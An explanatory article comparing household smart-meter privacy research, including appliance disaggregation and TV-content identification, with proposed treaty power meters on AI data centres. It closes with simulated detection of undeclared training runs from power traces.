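# Smart-meter privacy research and the power monitoring of AI facilities

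## Why compare a household electricity meter with a treaty meter on an AI facility?

Smart-meter privacy research is the study of what an outsider can learn from records of a building's electricity use, and how to limit it. Researchers began with private homes in the 1980s, and most of their results still concern homes. More recently, several AI governance groups have proposed power meters for data centres, so that one state could check whether another is keeping an agreement about AI. In both cases, someone outside measures the power flowing in and tries to work out what is happening inside. But the people on either side of the meter have quite different interests in the two cases, which limits how much of the household research a treaty could use.

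### The meter in the home

A smart meter measures a household's electricity use and sends the readings to the utility, so nobody has to visit to read it. *Smart Meter Data Privacy* (Asghar, Dán and colleagues, 2017) reserves the name for meters that can also receive prices or commands and exchange information with appliances, but measuring and reporting matter most for privacy. Meters in most countries take a reading about every 15 minutes, though some report only hourly or daily. Each reading gives the energy used since the last one, and dividing that by the time elapsed gives the average power. A series of these readings from one meter is called a load trace, and it shows how much power was drawn over time. At 15-minute intervals, a day's load trace contains 96 numbers.

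*SoK* (Jawurek, Kerschbaum and Danezis, 2012) lists several ways utilities use meter readings. They bill customers, forecast demand, settle up when customers use more or less than the supplier had contracted for, and detect electricity theft. Billing requires accurate readings but can wait until the end of the month. Running the network often requires readings in near real time, but in many cases the total for a whole feeder (the line that serves a neighbourhood) is enough.

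Electricity records raised privacy problems before smart meters existed. In the 1970s German police searched them for homes that used little power and whose bills were paid in cash, and so found the safe house of Rolf Heissler, a member of the Red Army Faction. A ruling at the time held the practice illegal. Frequent readings can reveal much more. Jawurek and colleagues describe how burglars could learn which houses are empty, and how the timing of prayers or low power use on the Sabbath could reveal religious observance. Years of stored readings might show the onset of an illness. Non-intrusive load monitoring (NILM) infers which devices are running from one meter on the whole building, so an outsider can follow individual appliances. According to Asghar and colleagues, researchers with a reading every half second could even estimate which television channel a household was watching. Such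 worries delayed the introduction of smart meters in several countries.

European law treats household meter readings as personal data, which a company may collect only for a stated purpose and only as far as that purpose requires. The British scheme that Jawurek and colleagues describe applies this rule by requiring one reading a month, letting customers opt out of daily readings, and collecting more frequent readings only from customers who opt in. Such rules work only if everyone who handles the data is honest, which is the main argument for technical protection. Researchers have proposed masking a home's load with a battery, summing readings over many homes, adding random noise, and having the customer's own equipment compute the bill.

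### What an AI agreement might ask for

A data centre is a building full of computers, and those discussed here hold thousands of specialised AI chips, used mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, by passing large amounts of data through it. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A chip that can train a model can generally also run one, so an inventory of the chips doesn't show which of the two they are doing.

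The operator is the company or state that runs the AI facility. The inspector is the outside party that checks on it and, in the proposals discussed here, owns and reads the meter.

Proposals for international AI agreements mostly target computing power. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) addresses two violations: unauthorised data centres, and unauthorised training runs inside known data centres. A run might be unauthorised because it lacked a licence or used more than an agreed number of arithmetic operations.

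A limit on training computation has a precedent in US regulation. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An NVIDIA A100, a chip from 2020, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. One such chip would need about 10,000 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 of them would need about a year. Nobody does that much computation at home, which is a large part of the appeal of regulating computing.

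*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible rules: mandatory safety tests, a halt to further development of a model judged too dangerous, public disclosure of the computing behind each model, and restrictions on military models. A power meter would be of little help in checking most of these, because its readings cannot show what a model has learned or what people use it for. It is relevant to whether training is going on that the operator has not declared, and to how much computing has taken place.

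### Why a power meter

A chip could log its own activity, but an inspector would have reason to doubt the log, because the chip belongs to the operator, runs the operator's software, and may come from a supplier the inspector does not trust. Security features built into chips also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting sensitive computing. If existing chips proved too insecure, somebody would have to replace them, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips at about $120 billion.

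An off-chip sensor is a separate device that takes a physical measurement from outside the chip. It could be added to an existing data centre, and its readings reach the inspector without passing through any hardware or software that the operator controls. In the simplest version, the inspector clamps a meter around an input cable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes that the inspector owns the meter, chooses its specification and seals it against tampering. The operator controls everything behind the meter, including which jobs run, when they run, and any equipment that stores or smooths power on the way to the chips.

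Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checking: analogue sensors such as power meters, on-chip features, taps on the network between chips, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage. The operator declares its work, and the inspector looks for signs of undeclared work. Declared jobs may run more slowly than they should, the chips may draw more power than those jobs explain, or the detailed pattern of the load may not match them. The meter cannot confirm that the declared work happened, so the inspector would also re-run samples of it on chips that both sides trust.

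Using one sensor per chip would require making and installing millions of devices. One per rack of servers would be far cheaper but less precise. Even at its best, off-chip checking is expected to suit only agreements that can tolerate a small share of the computing going unaccounted for.

Power data is also used in this literature to find secret facilities from outside, through grid records or intelligence. That is a different problem from metering a site the inspector already knows about, and the size of a load does not help much with it. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the load looks like that of any other data centre of that size. One estimate puts the number of such data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325, which is probably too low.

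Researchers have differed on what a meter could reveal. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues thought that an accurate energy total should give a reasonable estimate of the operations performed, at least for catching large violations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were less optimistic about identifying the kind of work from power use, which they expected to be difficult against a well-resourced state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. In April 2026, the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found no published study of how often power-based detection of training would raise a false alarm.

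In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham reported encouraging results for detecting training from simulated load traces. A month later, their *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) reported that power readings alone constrain the amount of computing only weakly. So a meter already looks better suited to detecting training than to establishing how much computing a facility does.

No public AI agreement requires a power meter. The nearest thing to a negotiation is between the United States and China, and it is not close to requiring one. In September 2026 the two presidents agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report on that agreement, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve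 humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no limits on training or inspections of data centres.

Researchers from the US and China are working on the problem together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) concluded in late November, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, that the available methods vary in maturity and that finding ones both sides accept will take more research and testing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in his summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and sending inspectors to check that they stay off. Working verification tools would let the data centres switch back on for permitted uses.

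### Where the two cases part

Privacy protection for households often relies on combining readings from many homes. A utility that wants to know the load on a street can add up the load of all its homes, and the total mostly hides one family's electricity use that evening. A treaty inspector wants to know about one particular facility, and adding the load of other buildings would obscure it. Anyone proposing a method that hides an individual in a group therefore has to specify what the group would be.

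The research on homes also treats the householder as the party who needs protection. Utilities do guard against dishonest customers: they build meters to resist tampering, and British rules let them collect readings without the customer's consent to investigate suspected fraud. But they are looking for stolen electricity and don't police which appliances a family runs. A family that hides its appliance use from the utility harms nobody, so a method that hides more is better, cost aside.

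An operator may have valuable secrets it is entitled to keep, such as model weights (the trained parameters), algorithms and customer data, while also hiding a treaty violation. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo proposes that the parties agree on a short list of claims that outsiders can check and withhold everything else, including details of unrelated infrastructure. This is sensible in principle, but the inspector does not know in advance which kind of operator is behind the meter. Kimpson and colleagues distinguish a compliant operator, who runs only the declared inference, from a benign one, who trains without trying to hide it, and a concealing one, who knows how the detector works and reshapes the load to evade it. A compliant operator with trade secrets might want to smooth its load trace for much the same reason as a cheat would. It might also do so without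 any wish for secrecy, since engineers already smooth the swings of training loads for the sake of the grid. Hiding more is therefore not clearly better, because past some point inspectors can no longer check compliance with the treaty.

The two meters also have to provide different information. To bill a home monthly at a flat price, a utility needs only the total, so a privacy method can remove everything else in the load trace without affecting the bill. An inspector looking for undeclared training needs to know what the facility is doing, which is the kind of information that is private in a home. The inspector also needs finer readings. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested requires a meter that samples at least twice a second and averages each reading over no more than half a second. At that minimum rate, the meter takes 1,800 readings in the time an ordinary household meter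 takes one. Researchers could guess the television channel from household readings at the same half-second interval. A treaty that only capped the amount of computing would be closer to the billing case, because the inspector would also need a total.

Householders worry mainly about who sees the readings. A state will also worry that a meter installed by a rival could contain hidden equipment for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, identical, openly published designs that both sides vet, physical scans of the installed devices, and strict limits on what they can transmit. Households have relied mostly on legal promises not to misuse their readings, which would presumably do little to reassure rival powers.

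A household result therefore carries over to an AI facility only if its assumptions hold there. For example, a utility checks for theft by comparing the energy entering a street with the sum of the meters along it, and a gap suggests a leak or theft. An inspector could similarly compare the energy entering a facility with the energy that the declared work should have used. But the household check has kilowatt-hours on both sides, while the facility declares a count of operations. Kimpson and colleagues stress that the energy used per operation is largely under the operator's control and invisible to the meter. The inspector can do the same arithmetic as the utility, but can't have the same confidence in the result without another way to determine the energy used per operation.

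## How can one meter reveal which appliances a home is using?

NILM works because most household appliances abruptly change a home's total power draw when switched on or off, and the size of the change differs between appliances. The technique began as a cheaper way for utilities to survey how much electricity refrigerators, water heaters and other appliances used. Utilities had to wire a sensor to each appliance in dozens or hundreds of homes, which few customers would accept. In the early 1980s George Hart, an engineer at MIT, proposed replacing the sensors with one meter outside the house and software to analyse its readings.

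### Hart's method

Hart's program compares successive readings to find steps, which are sudden changes from one steady level of power to another. It pairs each rise with a later fall of about the same size. The times of the two steps show when an appliance went on and off, and the program identifies the appliance by comparing their size with a list of known appliances. Measurements are never exact, so the program accepts approximate matches. In *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Data Acquisition Method* (Hart, 1984), a 100-watt bulb can account for any step between 95 and 105 watts.

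Two appliances can draw the same number of watts, so Hart also measured their reactive power, in volt-amperes reactive (VAR). Motors draw reactive power because some of their current only moves energy back and forth between the appliance and the grid. The example refrigerator in *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* draws 250 watts and 200 VAR. A small electric heater might also draw 250 watts, but almost no reactive power, so the two produce different steps. Without a list of appliances, the program can plot all the steps by watts and VAR and look for clusters. A cluster whose steps recur three or four times an hour, day and night, is probably a refrigerator.

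Suppose a house has a 2,000-watt kettle, that refrigerator and two identical 100-watt lamps, one in the hall and one in the bedroom. A router and other equipment that nobody ever switches off draw another 50 watts. One evening's load trace might contain these steps:

| Time | Step | New total | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:01 | +250 W, +200 VAR | 300 W | Refrigerator on |
| 18:04 | +100 W | 400 W | One lamp on |
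| 18:06 | +2,000 W | 2,400 W | Kettle on |
| 18:09 | −2,000 W | 400 W | Kettle off |
| 18:10 | +100 W | 500 W | Other lamp on |
| 18:16 | −250 W, −200 VAR | 250 W | Refrigerator off |
| 18:30 | −100 W | 150 W | One lamp off |
| 18:50 | −100 W | 50 W | Other lamp off |

The kettle ran for three minutes and used 0.1 kilowatt-hours. The refrigerator ran for 15 minutes and used about 0.06. One lamp was on from 18:04 to 18:10, both were on until 18:30, and one stayed on until 18:50, for a total of 66 minutes of lamp use. But the readings don't show which lamp came on first or which went off first, so four different histories fit the same load trace. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the bedroom light was on at 18:40. The constant 50-watt load can't be identified either, because it never produces a step.

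In Hart's view, better measurements would not help with the lamps, since truly identical appliances look the same in any measurement. Statistics help a little if people use the lamps independently. If one lamp is on for a fraction F<sub>1</sub> of the time and the other for F<sub>2</sub>, both are on for F<sub>1</sub>F<sub>2</sub> of the time, and exactly one is on for F<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>2</sub> − 2F<sub>1</sub>F<sub>2</sub>. (Hart's report has F<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>2</sub> − F<sub>1</sub>F<sub>2</sub> here, which is the share of the time that at least one is on.) A long record gives both figures, and solving a quadratic equation gives the two fractions, but not which one belongs to the bedroom lamp. The assumption of independence is also weak, because the same people use both lamps.

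Hart's first program used the load signatures of 17 appliances. Over periods of several days in a whole house, it recognised more than 90% of the steps larger than 200 watts. Hart's 1989 paper, *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows*, describes a prototype in three homes that found the clusters itself. It detected 75% to 90% of the times that the appliances it had identified switched on or off.

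Some errors came from two appliances switching at almost the same moment, which produces one combined step. The program can check whether any pair of known appliances adds up to that step, or wait for the two to switch off separately. More frequent readings make these overlaps rarer, but only up to a point, because most appliances take 0.1 to 1 second to settle at their new power level. Hart thought 2 to 10 readings a second was reasonable, though the field monitor in *Non-Intrusive Electrical Load Monitoring, a Technique for Reduced Cost Load Research* took only one.

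Washing machines and dishwashers pass through several states, such as filling, heating and spinning. Hart represented each machine as a diagram of its states, marked with the size of the power step between them. His method could not handle dimmable lights and variable-speed tools, because their power changes smoothly, without clean steps to match. He could only suggest discarding the periods when one was running.

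### Using the whole load trace

Later researchers mostly write the problem as an equation. In the simplest version, the metered power is the sum of each appliance's state times its power, plus noise:

y(t) = a<sub>1</sub>(t)P<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>(t)P<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>N</sub>(t)P<sub>N</sub> + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the reading at time t, and P<sub>1</sub> is the power the first of N appliances draws when running. Its state, a<sub>1</sub>(t), is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The noise term ε(t) covers measurement error and any load not on the list. The task is to find the set of states that brings the sum closest to the reading. At 18:05 in the example, the meter reads 400 watts. Subtracting the constant 50 leaves 350, which is the refrigerator plus either of two lamps.

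Every extra appliance doubles the number of combinations. Four appliances have 16, and 20 have more than a million, so trying them all soon becomes impractical, as *A Survey of Traditional and Emerging Deep Learning Techniques* (2025) points out. Several combinations may also fit a single reading equally well, and a faster computer would not solve that part of the problem. Rubio-Bustos, Calleja-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Building-Level Energy Disaggregation Using AI-Based NILM Techniques in Heterogeneous Environments*, conclude that the problem can be solved only if each appliance has a sufficiently distinctive pattern of use.

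A program can narrow the choice by considering the readings before and after each one. A hidden Markov model describes an appliance that moves between states that can't be observed directly. It has a typical power for each state and a probability for each possible move from one reading to the next. A factorial hidden Markov model combines one such model per appliance and treats each reading as the sum of the appliances' powers plus noise. The program then looks for the sequence of states that makes the whole load trace most probable.

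Suppose the family also owns a 2,000-watt fan heater. A 2,000-watt step could come from the heater or the kettle, but a kettle switches off within a few minutes and a heater may run for an hour. The model would attribute a 2,000-watt load lasting 40 minutes to the heater, even though no single reading distinguishes the two. It still could not tell the lamps apart, because they have the same power and are used in much the same way. Factorial models can work with infrequent readings and without labelled examples, but they become harder to use as the number of appliances grows.

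Researchers first applied deep neural networks to NILM in 2015. Training one usually requires power readings from the main meter and separate recordings of the individual appliances, which serve as the correct answers. In the most common design, the network takes a window of meter readings and estimates the power of one appliance at one moment. It learns patterns such as a dishwasher's cycle from many recorded examples, so nobody has to describe them by hand.

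With such recordings, the results can be very good. Schirmer and Mporas, in *On the Non-Intrusive Extraction of Residents’ Privacy and Security Sensitive Information*, trained a network on the first half of the data from one American house, with readings every few seconds, and tested it on the second half. It gave the right on/off state 97.4% of the time, averaged over nine appliances and circuits. This measure is weak for appliances that people rarely use, because a program that always answered "off" for the waste disposal unit would be right nearly all the time. The network also scored 97.1% on F1, a measure meant to correct for this. However, both scores are for the same appliances the network had trained on.

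All of these methods can work with a few readings a second or fewer. High-frequency NILM takes more than 1,000 readings a second, enough to record the shape of the current within each of the 50 or 60 mains cycles that occur every second. One of Hart's instruments took 64 samples per cycle. A plain heater draws current in a smooth sine wave, a large motor draws a more triangular wave, and electronic power supplies distort the wave in characteristic ways. These distortions appear as harmonics, which are extra components at multiples of the mains frequency. Hart found that harmonics helped little in identifying large appliances but could be quite useful for those below about 200 watts.

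Fast readings also capture how an appliance's current changes as it switches on. A vacuum cleaner's current starts high and decays over a few seconds as the motor gets up to speed, while a refrigerator's drops suddenly when its starting coil cuts out. *Nonintrusive Load Monitoring and Diagnostics in Power Systems* presents a monitor that recognises loads from such transients using off-the-shelf hardware, whereas earlier designs typically needed custom equipment. Rubio-Bustos and colleagues still consider the cost of high-frequency meters an obstacle to using them in many homes. The cost would matter much less for a treaty covering a few hundred sites.

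### What the readings revealed about people

Hart noticed early on that a list of appliance events also reveals the residents' daily habits. In one of his test homes, he inferred from the plots that somebody took a shower every day at noon, and the residents confirmed it. In another, he could tell when someone had made the water bed, because its heater ran for shorter periods when the blankets were on. He also wrote that he would be surprised if governments were not already using the method on foreign embassies, though he had no evidence that they were.

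These were observations in single homes. Occupancy, which would probably matter most to burglars, should be easier to infer than bed-making. Schirmer and Mporas divide appliances into those that run by themselves, such as refrigerators, those that people start and then leave, such as dishwashers, and those that run only with someone present, such as microwaves. A program that detects a microwave running could plausibly infer that someone is home. But they never check this inference against records of who was actually home, so their 97.4% figure applies to appliances, not occupancy. Low power use is also ambiguous, since the occupants may be asleep.

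The same two researchers tried to estimate the characteristics of households from much less frequent readings, taken every half hour in 700 London homes. Their network received one week of readings (336 numbers) at a time. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with savings, 0.83 with house value and 0.79 with income, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. It did far worse on the number of children (0.19) and the residents' average age (0.28). More surprisingly, the correlation was 0.78 for smoking and 0.82 for eating fruit.

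The result shows that a week of half-hourly readings contains information about a household's social position, but it doesn't show that such readings can identify a smoker. The homes came from 14 marketing categories, with 50 homes in each, and the "right answer" for every home was its category's average. A network that could only recognise a prosperous category from its electricity use would therefore still score well on fruit. How much the readings reveal about one family is unknown.

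*Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles* (Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known experiment, which concerned television. A commercial smart meter in one German home took a reading every two seconds. Asghar and colleagues give the interval as half a second, apparently because the 2012 paper states the rate as 0.5 per second. The difference matters when comparing the experiment with AI facilities, because the training detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested needs readings at least four times as often as the television experiment did. The family's LCD television dimmed its backlight in dark scenes and drew about 70 watts more for a white picture than for a black one, so a film's brightness affected the whole house's load.

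To recognise a film, the researchers first predicted how much power the television would draw while showing it. They measured the brightness b of each frame and found the level b<sub>min</sub> at which the television reached full power. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted power was b/b<sub>min</sub> for darker frames and 1 for brighter ones. They averaged these values over each two-second interval (50 frames) and split the results into five-minute chunks of 150 values. A program then slid each chunk along the load trace and reported a match wherever the correlation exceeded 0.85. With only lights and standby equipment running besides the television, the first five minutes of two films and a television episode gave correlations between 0.93 and 0.98.

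Normal household life produced many false matches. A long dark scene followed by a long bright one looks much like somebody switching on a lamp, so the researchers discarded any chunk whose values lay mostly in two narrow bands. They tested the program on 12 chunks, searching a collection of 653 video files. In the text, they report 11 correct identifications and one false match at the best settings, but their results table lists 8 and none for the same settings. The search still produced an average of 35.5 false matches a day when run on days of ordinary appliance use by the four residents. The researchers eliminated these by accepting a film only when two of its chunks appeared the right distance apart.

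The results depended heavily on the television. Of the six models the researchers tried, a Sony produced no correlation above 0.85 for any of the three films and one programme they list. An LG whose power varied by only about 1.5 watts exceeded 0.85 for one film. News broadcasts could not be identified on LCD sets because the studio lighting hardly changes.

In a follow-up, *Forensic Content Detection through Power Consumption* (2012), Greveler, Justus and Loehr searched a month of readings from one household for films they had played at random from a collection of 148. They report in one place that the program identified most of the content, and in another that it detected every film. The program also made a few false identifications. One five-minute chunk of *Pride and Glory* matched the load trace in 2,510 places. Dropping chunks that matched three or more times a day would have removed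 the false identifications without losing a film, but the researchers chose that rule after seeing the month's results.

Schirmer and Mporas later matched videos across two different monitors, with the load of other appliances mixed in. Three of their four algorithms were right more than 80% of the time. Such experiments simplify the problem in other ways. *Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation*, for example, assumes about 20 channels, no more than one television on, and no delay between the home and the reference recordings.

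In all of these experiments, the outsider already has a copy of whatever the household might be watching. That is a reasonable assumption for films and broadcasts, but not for home videos. Similarly, an inspector would not normally have a reference recording of a rival's secret training run.

### Homes and buildings outside the training data

A burglar has no recordings from sensors inside the house, and in most cases neither does a utility, so the useful test of a method is how well it works on a home that contributed nothing to its training. A microwave in one kitchen may draw different power from a microwave in the next, and families use the same machine differently. Rubio-Bustos and colleagues, writing in April 2026, still list poor transfer between settings, appliance types and regions among the main obstacles to practical use. Most labelled recordings come from homes in a few countries.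 A partial remedy is to train a network on plentiful data and then adjust only its last layers for a new setting, which reduces the work but still requires local examples.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *NILMFormer* (2025) addresses non-stationarity, the drift in a load's statistical properties over time. Later work includes *Lightweight and Scalable Transfer Learning Framework for Load Disaggregation* (March 2026) and *Ask for Any Appliance* (September 2026), which presents a large general-purpose model that users direct with prompts. *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (November 2026) returns to simpler methods for the same purpose. Studies use different datasets and measures of error, so there is no agreed accuracy figure for an unseen home, and the 97.4% from a familiar house can't serve as one.

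Rubio-Bustos and colleagues write that NILM has largely failed in commercial buildings, where many air conditioners and lights have overlapping load signatures. Yet they report that their own models reached an R<sup>2</sup> of up to 0.97 for commercial heating and cooling, and above 0.94 for complex industrial machines, where 1 would mean that the estimates matched the true load exactly. No single type of model was best everywhere, and the fit between model and load mattered more than the model's complexity. The industrial recordings all came from one animal-feed factory. The high scores there show that labelled examples from a site can make up for difficult loads, but they are little evidence that the models would work in other factories.

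Internò, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Energy Disaggregation with Digital Twin-generated Dataset and Efficient Data Augmentation*, tested whether a model works on industrial sites it wasn't trained on. They simulated the sites because companies keep their energy data confidential. The simulations covered an office, a car dealer and a logistics centre, each in three cities, with one reading a minute for a year. Industrial equipment often runs all the time at continuously varying power, and the total can swing by 30% to 50% over short intervals. In cases outside the training data, ordinary training gave a normalised error of 0.451, where 0 would be perfect. The error fell to 0.093 when the researchers added artificial training examples that scaled each machine's power up or down according to its share of the total. So a model can work on unfamiliar sites if its training data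 vary in the right way. However, the researchers had checked their simulator against real measurements for only one of the nine configurations, and each simulated site had just five categories of load.

### Which conditions does an AI facility meet?

NILM works best when there are few loads, their signatures are distinct, labelled examples are available, and readings are fast enough to capture the differences. Fast readings are easy to get at an AI facility because the inspector chooses the meter. The detector of Kimpson and colleagues needs at least two readings a second, which is also the lowest rate Hart recommended for homes in 1984.

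It fails the first if each chip counts as a load, because a facility may hold tens of thousands of chips, as well as pumps, fans and power supplies. *Determination of Load Composition Using Spectral Envelope Estimates* notes that even ordinary large sites typically have too many loads and events for reliable event detection, so a monitor would have to cover a smaller section. This is an argument for metering each rack of servers under a treaty, though that would cost more.

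The chips are also identical, so the problem of the two lamps recurs on a much larger scale. If the chips only switched on and off, an inspector could at best estimate how many were busy. But their power also varies with the work, which makes them more like Hart's dimmable lights. The treaty concerns the kind of work being done, so the inspector doesn't particularly need to know which chip is doing what. In synchronous training, thousands of chips speed up and slow down together, which could give training its own load signature. Simulations by Kimpson and colleagues suggest that it often does.

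Labelled examples are the condition that depends most on the operator. A household researcher gets them by attaching a sensor to each appliance. An inspector could ask the operator to run a known training job and record the load, or could make recordings at a friendly facility and hope that they also apply to the inspected one. Evidence from homes and factories suggests that recordings made on site would be considerably better, but a cheating operator could spoil them, for instance by running the sample job with settings that it never uses for real work. The families in the household experiments were not trying to mislead anyone, so their accuracy figures are probably too high for a facility whose operator is trying to mislead inspectors.

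## Can a power meter tell AI training from other work?

### Why training makes power rise and fall

Engineers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Each chip runs its share of a small batch of data through the model and calculates gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's parameters that would reduce its errors. The chips then combine their gradients over the network so that they all continue with the same updated parameters. Each round is called an iteration. This kind of training is called synchronous because no chip can start the next batch until the slowest has finished.

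A chip can draw close to its rated maximum power while computing and close to its idle power while exchanging gradients, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, so they have seen this in production. All the chips stop computing at nearly the same moment, so the whole facility's power falls and rises once per iteration. This is the training cycle. With two-second iterations, its frequency is half a cycle per second, or 0.5 hertz (Hz).

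The swing grows with the number of chips. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips would produce a swing of 66.7 megawatts where the facility connects to the grid. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that if a job runs on several campuses, the pause affects all of them at almost the same time, and their loads rise and fall together.

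Inference has no comparable reason to pause. Requests arrive at irregular times, and some need far more work than others. The serving software adds new requests to a batch and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Each request begins with a short burst of heavy computing while the model reads the prompt, followed by the slower generation of an answer. The power still fluctuates, sometimes by a lot, but the fluctuations spread over many frequencies. There are exceptions, such as a model processing a long queue of similar documents overnight, and these could cause false alarms.

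### What grid engineers have measured

Utilities care about the training cycle because a steady swing in power draw at the wrong frequency can set off oscillations in the grid or strain the shafts of nearby generators. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) examines whether utilities' existing instruments can measure the cycle. The report, written for NASPI, a US government-funded programme, puts the cycle at 0.1 to 1 Hz, with faster fluctuations inside each computing phase.

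The usual instrument is a phasor measurement unit (PMU), which sits on the grid side of the connection and typically reports 30 or 60 times a second. The technical standard requires every PMU to be accurate for swings from 0.1 Hz to at least 2 Hz, which covers the training cycle as the report describes it. In a simulated test at 1 Hz, PMU readings showed practically the same swing size as a full recording of the electrical waveform. At 20 Hz, the filtering in a standard PMU design removed about 80% of the swing. In *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, a US Department of Energy summary, Jenkins (2026) likewise writes that PMUs measure slow swings very well but miss or misrepresent fast ones.

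A meter can misrepresent a fast power swing. In October 2024, PMU readings from a large site in Texas indicated an oscillation of about 7.5 Hz and 25 megawatts, but a faster recorder at the same location showed that it was about 23 Hz and 50 megawatts. A meter that reports 30 times a second cannot represent anything above 15 Hz. If a faster swing gets past its filters, it appears at a false, lower frequency (here 30 − 23 = 7 Hz), an effect called aliasing. Aliasing would also affect a treaty meter, at much lower frequencies.

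But the Texas site was mining cryptocurrency, and Chatterjee and colleagues ran their own tests on synthetic signals. They show only one load profile from a real AI data centre, reproduced from a paper by NERC, the North American grid reliability body, and mention that the utility American Electric Power has reported similar ones. This is good evidence that existing instruments can measure a swing as slow as the training cycle, but much weaker evidence about how training typically looks from outside the data centre.

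A longer record comes from Dominion, a utility in Virginia, where many data centres are concentrated. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of 160 documents, describes a year of Dominion's grid readings that contained an oscillation of about 0.4 Hz. The grid's engineers first took it for a stability problem and later traced it to the computers' work cycle. An outside meter can therefore detect a data centre's work cycle, but the review's account does not establish that the work was training. Cheerla found that almost all the other research on such oscillations uses synthetic load profiles or profiles derived from the computers' own logs.

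Utilities have begun to limit power swings. Southern Company, for example, allows swings of no more than 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz at a facility's connection point. Such limits will shrink the signal an inspector looks for, but a swing of several megawatts may still be easy to detect if little else in the facility has a steady rhythm.

### Searching for a line that wanders

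To find out how often a meter would recognise training, researchers need many load traces whose cause they know. Facilities don't publish them, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated a facility. They took the training load from a model that Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built to study grid stability. In that model, iteration i lasts

T<sub>i</sub> = 1 / [f<sub>0</sub>(1 + ξ<sub>i</sub>)]

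where f<sub>0</sub> is the run's basic frequency, between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and ξ<sub>i</sub> is a random variation of about 10%. Computing fills 55% to 80% of each iteration, and power drops by about 30% for the rest.

Kimpson and colleagues added a slower drift because the timing of real training varies. Every chip waits for the slowest, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for minutes or hours.

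The simulated facility gives 90% of its AI power to one dominant job. Four small training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning runs, which adapt existing models using less data, share the other 5%. The inspector has to decide whether the dominant job is training or, as the operator has declared, inference. The researchers wrote their own model of inference's power use, with random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz that slowly vary in strength, plus short pulses for incoming prompts. They deliberately made it noisy, with more total fluctuation power than training in the frequency range they search.

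Training can be recognized because its power fluctuations are concentrated at one frequency. A spectrum is a graph of the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency, and a steady cycle appears in it as a narrow peak, or line. Standard methods can detect the line if its frequency stays constant, but if the frequency drifts during a five-minute load trace, the peak spreads out and these methods miss it.

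The detector therefore follows the line as it moves. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and computes a spectrum for each. It divides the band from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz into 23 narrow bins, and compares the power in each bin with the median bin of the same frame. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the bin's contrast, L. The detector then looks for the path through the frames, one bin per frame, with the highest score:

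V = (total contrast along the path − total number of bins jumped) / number of frames

A path can follow the line to a neighbouring bin, but each jump subtracts one point from its score. Suppose a path is in a bin with median power, where L = 0, and the neighbouring bin has 20 times that power, where L is about 3. Moving there adds about three points and subtracts one, so the path moves. Random noise also produces bright bins, but they are scattered, so the penalties for jumping between them would cancel most of the gains.

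There are about 10<sup>49</sup> possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, by keeping only the best path to each bin at each frame. Astronomers use the same approach to search for faint gravitational waves whose frequency drifts. If the best path's score exceeds a threshold, the detector reports training. In one example with inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

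The researchers set that threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of five-minute traces from the facility running inference. At that false-alarm rate, it detected every training trace when the drift was moderate and 96% at the largest drift they tried. A conventional search for a fixed line detected 98% with no drift, but only 59% when the frequency typically strayed by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it strayed by 0.4 Hz. The tests used 200 traces of each kind, so the 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to two inference traces.

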